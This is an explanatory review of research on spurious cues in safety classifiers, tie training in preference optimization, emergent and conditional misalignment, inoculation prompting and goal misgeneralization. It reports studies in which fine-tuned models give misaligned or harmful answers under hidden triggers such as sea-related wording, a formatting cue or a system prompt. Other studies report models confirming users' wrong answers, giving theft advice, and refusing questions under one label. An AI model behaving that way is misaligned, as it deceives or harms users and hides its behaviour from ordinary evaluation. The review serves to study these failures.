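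The team defined 37 properties, each with two opposite values. Some are mechanical, such as capital letters or a planted random string. Others concern style (hedged or confident, emotional or neutral) or content (true or false claims, harmful or harmless advice). Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could fill a four-cell table. The team trained a classifier on each of the two diagonals of every table, including one that separated English code from Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests.

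Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked both properties of each passage separately. The two classes used the same list of topics so that topic could not serve as a third cue.

The team built two main kinds of classifier from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. For the *fine-tuned* classifier, they kept training all of the model's weights until it answered X or Y correctly after each passage. For the *probe*, they left the model unchanged, averaged its activations (the numbers it computes internally) over each passage, and trained a linear classifier on those averages.

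### A strength score for each cue

The log-odds of an answer are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other answer. In a contest between cues A and B, let D(A, B) be the log-odds of the answer that A indicates, averaged over the two missing cells. It is positive if the classifier follows A and negative if it follows B. The team gave every cue a strength s, fitted by least squares so that

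D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4, the classifier would favor the answer based on language by 5 nats, or odds of about 148 to 1. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result.

The team tested the scores by refitting them with one pair left out and then predicting the result for that pair. They also checked whether the results were transitive, meaning that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C.

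| | Fine-tuned classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner predicted correctly in left-out pairs** | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| **Share of variance in D explained (R²)** | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| **Transitive triples** | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| **Rank correlation with four other models** | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

Differences in passage length predicted which cue won only 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout did no better than chance. One number per cue therefore accounts for most outcomes when two cues compete. But the numbers come from the contests themselves, so a designer can't use them to predict how strong a new cue will be before anyone has trained a classifier on it.

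For probes, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Suppose that cue A shifts the averaged activations by a vector a in one direction or the other, and cue B shifts them by b. The two training classes then lie at a + b and −a − b, and the probe's weights point along a + b. A conflict passage at a − b gets the score

(a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|²,

so the probe follows whichever cue shifts the activations more. In the classifier with the 4-to-1 proxy, the same arithmetic gave 16 − 1 = 15. The measured shifts match the probe strengths well, even for oddities such as leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits.

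This account fits fine-tuned classifiers less well, and the two methods' rankings of cue strength correlate at only 0.63. A planted string barely changes the average activation over a whole passage, but it was often a strong cue in fine-tuning. The team suspects that a fine-tuned model learns to attend to such a string wherever it occurs. Consistent with this, activations at the last position before the answer predicted cue strength in fine-tuning better than averaged activations did (0.85 against 0.63).

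### Why safety classifiers are at risk

Leetspeak and the language a passage is written in, which both show in almost every word, were among the strongest cues. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest.

Suppose a company wants to detect sycophancy, and all its examples of sycophancy come from conversations in which the user was asking for reassurance. The classifier may learn to detect requests for reassurance instead. It would then pass a test on held-out data from the same source but miss sycophancy towards users who weren't asking for reassurance. Because models mostly rely on the other cue when sycophancy is one of two predictive cues, the classifier could also learn many other accidental regularities in the examples instead of sycophancy, including traces of the method that produced them.

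These cues might be weak only because the passages contained too little of them, since a passage counted as lying if it made a single false claim. The team therefore made the losing cue more intense, for example by making every sentence false. A classifier trained on emotional lies and neutral truths still grouped a neutral passage of absurd lies with the neutral truths, by a margin of 5.6 nats. Across all cues, greater intensity moved the fine-tuned classifiers by 3.7 nats on average, which changed the winner in 58% of the near-tied contests. It moved the probes by only 0.22 nats and changed the winner in one contest out of 663. Low intensity can therefore explain some of the narrow losses but not the large ones.

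In Qwen3.6-27B, a model about 16 times as large, all the safety-related cues became stronger under fine-tuning, harmfulness by a large amount and the others by less. The gains were generally smaller for probes.

Adding conflict examples with the intended label helped both kinds of classifier, and the effect depended on the number of such examples rather than their share of the data. Under the compression account of Marty and colleagues, this may be because each exception adds roughly the same number of bits to an encoding of the data that relies on the wrong cue, however many ordinary examples there are.

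The team also added a whole third cell to the training data, such as English code labelled as code, and tested on the fourth. The classifier got the fourth cell right in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the proxy was more than about 12.7 nats stronger, and most of these failures involved safety behaviours such as lying. Partially correcting the data is therefore least reliable for the cues needed for safety classifiers.

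### Naming the cue, and reversing the correlation

A prompt can tell a language model which cue to use. In one version, the team asked it to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained, "ignoring every other property of the text". Such instructions made fine-tuned classifiers rely more on the named cue in the large majority of the 1,326 combinations of cue pair and named cue. The classifiers relied less on some of the strongest cues when these were named, perhaps because there was little room for an increase. In the 27B model, the instructions worked even when the named cue was lying.

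Naming the cue in the instruction hardly affected the probe results, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced its activations. Naming the cue seems to change how the model uses a property when it answers, rather than how strongly the passage's activations encode it. Fine-tuning is therefore the better choice when someone knows the intended cue but can't remove the correlation.

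Reversing the correlation between two cues usually didn't change which one the model learned, as would be expected if each cue had a single strength, but there were clear exceptions. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but when the passages were confident and sad or hedged and happy, it learned confidence. Reversal also changed which cue the model learned when sycophancy competed with hedging. These exceptions occurred almost only in fine-tuning, usually between cues whose activations overlap, and the team found no rule that predicts them.

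Fine-tuning was also unstable when the cues were closely matched. About 40% of these runs ended with the model giving the same answer to nearly every passage. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which cue the model relied on, much as random initialization determines which of several similar cues a model relies on in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem.

An automated AI research system carried out most of the experiments from human ideas, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The write-up's author thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. The main worry is the generated text. Mislabelled passages could make lying look like a weaker cue than it is, while a telltale style in the generated lies would make it look stronger. The models agree well with each other, but this doesn't address the concern because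 they all trained on passages from the same source.

The project's main experiments train classifiers, but an earlier version with 21 cues also trained models to behave differently in the two classes, for example to tell the truth in one and lie in the other. In all the well-separated pairs of cues, the model's behaviour followed the same cue as the classifier. Models trained on preferences also followed the same cues.

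### Training on ties

Developers often train chat models on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, the margin m is the change in the better response's log-probability during training minus the change in the worse one's, multiplied by a constant. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), the same function used for two-class classifiers. If better responses also tend to be longer, the model can increase its margins by favoring longer responses.

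Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse a linear version of preference optimization with one weight per cue. They prove that, if margins stay small, a proxy generally keeps some weight even with unlimited data. The proxy can keep weight because preferred responses contain more of it on average, or because it varies with the intended cues and receives part of their weight.

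The two contributions cancel, however, if the probability of preferring one response is a logistic function of the intended cues alone and the correlation is incomplete. The proxy's weight then goes to zero as the data grow, as in any correctly specified logistic regression. The linear model therefore keeps relying on the proxy only if the choices depart from this form, for instance because annotators themselves like long answers. With limited data and a nearly complete correlation, a model can rely on the proxy even when the choices follow this form.

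The proposed remedy, *tie training*, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in the proxy. Each tie enters the data as an ordinary comparison with a randomly chosen winner. Averaged over both possible labels, its loss is

½·[log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m)],

which is lowest at m = 0, where it equals 0.69. At m = 2 it is 1.13. The intended cues are equal in the two responses, so they add nothing to the margin, and the model can lower this loss only by reducing its reliance on the proxy. Once that reliance is gone, the ties stop changing the weights.

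In the simplest linear case, adding ties to the data shrinks the proxies' weights to at most α/(α + (1 − α)·r) of their former size, where α is the share of ordinary pairs in the data and r is the proxies' variance in ties divided by their variance in ordinary pairs. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and r = 5, the weights shrink to at most 37.5% of their former size.

Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, also describe an experiment with a neural network on artificial data. When they reversed the correlation between proxies and quality, the network trained on ordinary pairs was right only about 25% of the time, whether it was trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. When they replaced a quarter of the training data with ties, accuracy reached about 70% once there were 32,000 pairs.

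In their experiment with a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to recommend one of two invented hotels described in the prompt. Price, distance to a convention center, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees did not affect a hotel's value, but in training they had a correlation of 0.99 with it. The test kept, removed or reversed that correlation. Two of the training sets added ties to the ordinary pairs, at a rate of 30%.

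| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary pairs only** | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| **With ties that differed little in the proxies** | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| **With ties that differed strongly in the proxies** | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Even without ties, the model scored above chance when the correlation was reversed, so it had not relied on the proxies alone. Both sets with ties contained the same amount of data, so the middle row serves as a control, and the extra ten points in the last column must come from the kind of tie. The model with the best ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, which is odd because leftover reliance on the proxies would have the opposite effect. The model may have learned to avoid the proxies slightly, or the reversed test may have been easier.

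Some ties are also more useful than others. The model learns nothing from a tie whose margin m is already 0, while a large margin shows that the model still favors one response for irrelevant reasons. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the ties with the largest margins, positive or negative. This requires running the model on each pair, but not knowing what the proxies are. They prove that this method is the best possible on average for small amounts of tie training, if the differences within ties follow a particular normal distribution. In their experiments, some of which used language models, choosing ties this way reduced reliance on proxies about as much as choosing them at random, but with fewer ties.

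Tie training depends on someone recognizing equally good responses. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a reader pointed out that developers often see only whether a response looks good. They could use a careful judge to find responses that look equally good on close inspection but not at first glance. The authors agreed that such ties would make the model rely less on first impressions, but said they could not train it to a higher standard than the careful judge's. If that judge is fooled, the ties may teach the model to treat a good response and a deceptive one as equally good.

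In principle, ties also work against proxies that nobody has listed, as long as some of the tied pairs happen to differ in them. The hotel experiment doesn't test this, because the experimenters knew the proxies and used them to choose the ties. It also used no real preference data, and its model had only about a billion parameters.

### When narrow data teach a broader rule

Fine-tuning data can also fail to show how broadly a behaviour should apply. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code that users didn't ask for may also lie or give dangerous advice in unrelated conversations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The data fit both a narrow rule about code and a general disposition to do harm.

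Even fine-tuning on harmless answers can have this effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer questions about art, music and literature with eccentric tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions, but a model trained on popular tastes did not.

In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the training data contained a cue that marked when the model should misbehave. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were normal. The narrowest rule that fits this data is to poison fish recipes. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But it gave some when the team reworded the questions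 to mention the sea or fishing. For example, 8.7% of its replies to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, as were 4.3% of its replies to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry. The model had extended the cue from fish dishes to the sea, and the behaviour from poisonous recipes to other kinds of harm.

Mixing harmless data of a different kind into the training set also left the misaligned behaviour tied to a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) asked for the answer in the form of a Python string. An evaluation with ordinary questions would therefore have missed nearly all of the misaligned behaviour. In a separate experiment, they trained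 a model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The further training lowered the rate under the coding prompt to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without the prompt.

### Inoculation prompting

The Redwood team named the cue that the classifier should use. In *inoculation prompting*, which two groups developed independently in 2025, developers instead name the behaviour that the model should not learn. They instruct the model to produce that behaviour during training, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

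Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, so the two traits always occurred together. The model then answered unrelated questions in capitalized Spanish. They also trained a model with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of every example. When tested without that instruction, this model answered in English, still often in capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. The Spanish instruction also made capitals less frequent in GPT-4.1, though not in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

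Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This resembles a deliberate use of gradient starvation. Because the instruction already makes Spanish likely, the examples supply little further gradient for speaking Spanish in general.

A two-stage experiment supports this explanation. Researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then used these sentences as inoculation prompts while training the model on capitalized Spanish responses. "You are Bob" worked about as well at preventing the model from learning to answer in Spanish as the direct instruction did, although it doesn't mention the language. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so the explanation is incomplete.

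The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still learned to write insecure code or express odd tastes, but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. For insecure code, a similarly worded control instruction that didn't mention the code's flaws did not have this benefit.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a proxy in the sense used for classifiers. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and the rest scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this relationship. Adding an instruction during training that described the correlation recovered most of the accuracy lost because of it. Instructions that attributed the higher scores to food or shoe size worked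 much worse, so the instruction has to describe the actual proxy to work well.

In another of their experiments, Gemma 2B Instruct learned to solve greatest common divisor problems from conversations in which the user always proposed the correct answer. The model confirmed the answer and then worked through the solution. The data fit two rules, confirming correct answers and confirming any answer the user proposes, and the trained model often confirmed wrong answers. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced how often it did this. Changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit.

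Developers can compare candidate instructions before training by measuring how strongly each one elicits the unwanted behaviour from the original model. Wichers and colleagues found that this measure correlated with an instruction's later success as an inoculation, at 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other settings. The comparison failed for a base model that did not follow instructions. Preliminary results also suggested that inoculation can weaken with longer training. The method requires developers to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, so they cannot use it against proxies that nobody has noticed.

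Inoculation may also leave a model with the same behaviour, triggered by a different cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all with the same unusual formatting. When asked for its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. They repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the inoculated models gave that name in at most 1% of replies without a system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% with the inoculation prompt. The rate was also substantial under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though results varied widely between training runs. Some of the models apparently associated the persona with the prompt's wording more than with its meaning.

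The source of the training answers also affects the result. GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When later given the exact inoculation prompt, it produced misaligned replies 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% of the time if another model had written them. It produced none when given harmless or opposite prompts. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

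## Documented cases of goal misgeneralization

An agent that follows the wrong cue can carry out a long series of skilled actions towards the wrong end, whereas a classifier would only give a wrong label. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues published most of the standard examples in 2022. In each case, a policy could do well in training by following either of two cues, but a later change in the situation meant that the two cues led to different behavior.

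| Case | Intended cue | Proxy | What tied them together | What separated them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CoinRun** | The coin | The right end of the level | The coin was always at the right end | Coins in random places |
| **Maze with cheese** | The cheese | The top right corner | The cheese was always in that corner | Cheese in random places |
| **Maze with a line** | The target's shape | The target's colour | The target was always a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem |
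| **Keys and chests** | Chests opened | Keys collected | There were twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests |
| **Coloured spheres** | The correct order | The partner's path | The partner always knew the order | A partner that took a wrong order |
| **Monsters** | Apples, and shields only while monsters remain | Shields at all times | Episodes ended while monsters were still around | Longer episodes |
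| **Trees** | The long-run supply of trees | Trees chopped now | The agent was too clumsy to run out of trees | The agent's own improvement |
| **Arithmetic dialogue** | How many values are unknown | Whether the model has asked a question yet | Every example had two unknowns | Sums with no unknowns |

### Coins, mazes and keys

Langosco and colleagues adapted games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically. They trained each agent on 100,000 levels with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the level.

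Training on varied levels taught the agent to handle unfamiliar obstacles, but the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end.

They then trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a growing share of the training levels. For each agent, they measured how often it died or got stuck, which is a failure of skill, and how often it reached the end of a test level without the coin. The second kind of failure became rarer as the share grew, and placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels was enough to reduce it greatly. At that share, an agent that ignored every misplaced coin would lose at most 0.2 of the 10 points per level on average, so a small difference in reward was enough to change what the agent learned.

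In Puli and colleagues' linear experiment, exceptions made up about 10% of the training data and still did not correct the model. The absolute numbers may explain part of the difference. That model had about 100 exceptions and could memorize them, while 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, each requiring a long series of correct actions.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end missed coins less often than this, so the coin had some influence on it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that the coin had hardly any influence.

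In another variation, Shah and colleagues spread all the coins evenly over the last fifth of the training level instead of placing a few anywhere. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the test levels, including regions where it had never seen one in training. Other researchers later tried to get the same result from unlabelled levels, or let the agent ask for help.

Partial correction worked less well in the maze experiments. An agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner went to that corner in the test, wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged this region step by step. The agents got better at mazes with the cheese anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This may be because going to the corner still helped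 in training, since it brought the agent close to the cheese and left only a short search. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent gets no reward for running past a coin.

In the second maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so position was not a useful cue. It then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Hermann and Lampinen likewise found that networks represent colour more readily than shape. Whether the agent's choice was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, since it would have been correct for an agent meant to collect yellow things.

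In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Every key is worth collecting when there are twice as many chests as keys, but half the keys are useless when the ratio is reversed. In the reversed case, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

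The detours reduce the agent's reward because training discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step. A 100-step detour makes a later chest worth about 10% less. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys because it collects them more often than it opens chests, and the two were correlated in training.

### The actor and the critic learned different proxies

The CoinRun agent may have learned to reach the right end of the level, to head for the tall wall behind the coin, or simply to move right. Its training method uses two networks that share their early layers. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's actions training reinforces.

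Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. But the actor went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

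The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. A correct critic might not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization, because the actor can learn its own proxy. The experiment also shows how researchers can narrow down hypotheses about an agent's goal by finding a situation in which two candidate goals require different actions.

### A formal test for goals

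Langosco and colleagues' formal definition asks whether a goal explains the agent's behaviour better than a fixed set of reactions does. It builds on earlier work that distinguishes *agents*, which act to achieve an objective, from *devices*, which map each observation to an action. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what happened in one episode. Its probability under each hypothesis is

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R)·η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d)·η(d).

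The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and the second over possible devices d. The weights η are prior probabilities, meaning how plausible each R or d is before observing the agent. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in the test environment, its reward is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over its trajectories.

A goal can be a shorter explanation of an agent's behaviour than a list of its actions, because one goal can account for many moves. Suppose an agent walks 20 steps by the shortest route across a grid of 400 squares. If every square is equally likely to be the destination, specifying the right one takes log 400, or about 6 nats, however long the walk is. A lookup table that gives one of four actions for each square takes log 4, or about 1.4 nats, for every new square, which comes to about 28 nats for the whole walk.

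Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a grid of this size. Their devices were simpler than the one in the calculation because their only input was the type of square ahead. The table gives the negative log-probability of four kinds of trajectory under each hypothesis. A smaller number means that the hypothesis explains the trajectory better.

| Behaviour | As an agent | As a device |
|---|---|---|
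| **Reaches the goal in its usual place** | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| **Goes to the old place after the goal has moved** | 14.1 | 30 |
| **Moves at random until it meets a memorized route** | 72 | 69 |
| **Reaches the goal wherever it is** | 10.5 | 30.5 |

The definition classifies all four trajectories correctly. However, Langosco and colleagues scripted them to be clear examples of each kind, so the test does not show that the definition would work on a trained network. They did not apply the definition to the video games, and they acknowledge that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments and that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over objectives.

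Whether the CoinRun agent counts as a device also depends on which devices the second sum includes. The rule "move right, and jump when something is in the way" is short and includes no destination. If that rule were in the set of devices with a reasonable prior probability, the agent might well count as a device.

### Two parameter settings that agree in training

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralization that also covers systems trained without rewards. They start from two settings of a model's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, that both score well in training but behave differently in the test. These settings give two functions from the near-optimal set discussed earlier.

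A simple example is an assistant that learns to book flights by watching what a customer, Alice, chooses. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops, and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. In both choices the assistant observed, she took the only nonstop flight.

| Flight (price, stops, night) | Score with Alice's weights (−1, −5, −3) | Score with weights (1, −5, 2) |
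|---|---|---|
| **First choice: 7, 0, yes (taken)** | −10 | 9 |
| 4, 1, yes | −12 | 1 |
| 8, 1, no | −13 | 3 |
| **Second choice: 8, 0, yes (taken)** | −11 | 10 |
| 5, 1, yes | −13 | 2 |
| 7, 1, no | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight that Alice took. Now suppose she has to choose between two nonstop flights, a day flight priced at 4 and a night flight priced at 8. Her own weights give them scores of −4 and −11, so she would take the day flight. The other weights give them scores of 4 and 10, so an assistant that had learned those weights would book the night flight.

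Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in terms of a model's capabilities and goals. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, gets it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in a new setting but its behaviour there is consistent with another goal and not the intended one. The flight assistant is capable of the intended task because changing three numbers would make it choose as Alice does.

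Behaviour in one setting is usually consistent with several goals, so the definition does not identify a single true one. It also does not predict which of these goals training will produce. Later experiments address that question.

### A misleading partner, shields and trees

In the sphere task, the partner sometimes left partway through an episode, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the order. The agent got no reward for following, but it was also trained to predict where the partner was, which probably made the partner's path a more available cue. In the test, the misleading partner stayed throughout, and the agent kept following it. In principle, the agent could have learned a rule such as "stop following when the reward is negative", but training did not require one.

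The monster game takes place on a 14-by-14 grid. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster, unless it carries a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced the game without monsters during training, behaved almost exactly as it should.

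The short episodes did contain evidence against the proxy, because the agent earned points for apples and never for a shield. Its final behavior was between what the two goals would produce, and it collected more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have.

In the tree game, the agent learns continuously in an environment that never resets. It earns reward by chopping trees, and there can be at most ten trees at a time. With n trees left, the chance that a new one appears at each step is 0.3·log(1 + n)/log 11, with a minimum of one in a million. This chance is about 29% with nine trees left and 9% with one. With none left, a new tree takes about a million steps to appear on average.

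At first the agent chopped so badly that there were nearly always ten trees, and any improvement in its chopping raised its reward. When it became competent, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world it was learning in, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop only when seven or more trees remained. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the agent never recovered.

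This case is weaker evidence of goal misgeneralization than the others. The agent had never seen a shortage of trees, so it had little opportunity to learn how they grow back and may not have known how to chop sustainably. Its slow recovery is also ambiguous, because a world without trees provides almost no rewards to learn from.

### The language-model cases

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6 by asking the user for the unknown values and then giving the result. All ten expressions had two unknowns. For expressions with one or three unknowns, the model mostly produced the right number of questions. But for 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had replied with the value.

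The model's behaviour therefore fits a rule of asking at least one question before answering, rather than exactly two. It did this even though the prompt described a computer that gives the answer once it knows every value. The model could usually do the arithmetic, but it made some mistakes, in one case giving −4 instead of 2 as the value of 6 + (−4).

InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on the details of its training. If the training included hardly any harmful questions, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer to harmless questions" would have earned the same reward, and this would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people who rated the answers to put helpfulness first, so they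 may have preferred harmful answers like this one. In that case, the model did what training rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues do not settle whether this was goal misgeneralization.

### Goals, habits and missing skills

Critics doubt that these systems have goals. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, argues that the examples conclusively show only behavioural misgeneralization, because researchers observed the systems' behaviour, not what the systems had learned internally. She quotes Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, who says of such a system that "maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic".

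This objection is stronger for some cases than for others. The CoinRun agent's behaviour is consistent with a habit of moving right, and its passage through the permeable wall makes that explanation more plausible. A similar habit is a weaker explanation for the maze agent, which reached the corner in mazes it had never seen. Walls in these mazes often force a detour away from the corner, so a habit of moving up and right would have left the agent stuck. Even this does not show that the agent represents the corner as a goal.

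Hadshar also considers the reply that the distinction may not matter, since a capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice. This reply is reasonable for behaviour researchers have already seen, but the distinction matters for predicting new behaviour. A system with a goal should find another way when its usual one is blocked, while a system with a habit may fail.

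A wrong goal can also be hard to tell from a missing skill. Hadshar gives the example of a skin tumour classifier that learned to associate rulers in the photographs with cancer. It can be described either as good at detecting rulers or as bad at detecting cancer. Shah and colleagues count such classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralization, but a classifier only gives answers, so there is no separate skill to observe when the answers are wrong. An agent that jumps over every obstacle on its way to the wrong place is a clearer case, because its skill at getting past obstacles can be observed.

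In some agents, failures of skill and failures of goals have a common cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Better estimates make an agent more competent and also lead it to reject some targets that it should not pursue. The definition given by Shah and colleagues suggests testing doubtful cases by training the system briefly in the new setting and seeing how quickly it learns the intended task.

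### How artificial the cases are

Hadshar found no examples of goal misgeneralization in deployed systems, and she describes some of the differences between training and test as obvious and crude. Placing every coin at the end of the level is an artificial choice. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it occurs. They propose measuring its frequency by changing features that never vary in training, one at a time, and counting how many changes lead to a wrong goal.

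The changes can also arise naturally. In the tree game, the agent caused the change by getting better at its task. Real training data also have features that stay fixed until the world changes. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that has learned to book restaurants rather than whatever kind of meeting its user prefers.

The Gopher experiment is a possible counterexample to another objection, that researchers have shown the effect only in video games. It qualifies if one accepts that ten sample dialogues count as training and that asking a needless question counts as pursuing a goal. Shah and colleagues' definition allows both, but the stakes were trivial and the experiment didn't change the model's weights. The language model trained only on examples in which the user's proposed solution was correct learned to confirm any solution a user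 proposed. This is arguably a better counterexample, because ordinary training on correct data produced the behaviour.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to produce a similar failure in language models. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to imitate two characters who answer multiple-choice questions. Alice answers correctly when the question is labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses when it is labeled "Distribution: B". Bob does the opposite. The resulting model acted as each character about half the time.

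The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero when the same questions were labelled B. The original model had scored 65%, so the later model had kept most of its knowledge but refused to answer questions labelled B. Other models showed the same pattern, as did a version of the experiment in which the characters gave wrong answers instead of refusing.

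Barzdukas and colleagues also prove, for a simplified mixture of fixed policies, that training eliminates every policy that earns less reward than the best one. If several policies are equally good in training, the one with the highest initial probability increases its lead over the others. This resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's result about cues, in which a small initial advantage also grows.

The experiment shows that rewarding correct answers in one setting can suppress them in another without removing the knowledge behind them. It gives little evidence about which goal training would favour by itself, because the experimenters left the intended policy out of the mixture and neither character answered under both labels. They describe their construction as deliberately simple and possibly unlike natural failures.

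### Causal confusion

Some researchers regard goal misgeneralization as a result of *causal confusion*, in which a learner mistakes something that accompanies an outcome for its cause. In CoinRun, touching the coin causes the reward, and being at the right end merely accompanies it. The agent can't discover this by experiment. It can't move the coin, and because touching the coin ends the level, it has little chance to learn whether reaching the right end without a coin earns a reward. Someone else has to intervene, as the experimenters did by placing some coins at random.

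This reading explains why 100,000 varied levels did not help but 2,000 levels of the right kind did. Designers who don't know the proxy can't be sure their levels include that kind.

The reading fits some of the other cases less well. In the keys-and-chests game, collecting a key does help cause the reward, since no chest opens without one. Shields do protect the agent from monsters. Those agents learned to pursue objects that were useful in training, and they failed by continuing to pursue them when they no longer served any purpose.

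### Unintended actions reported in 2026

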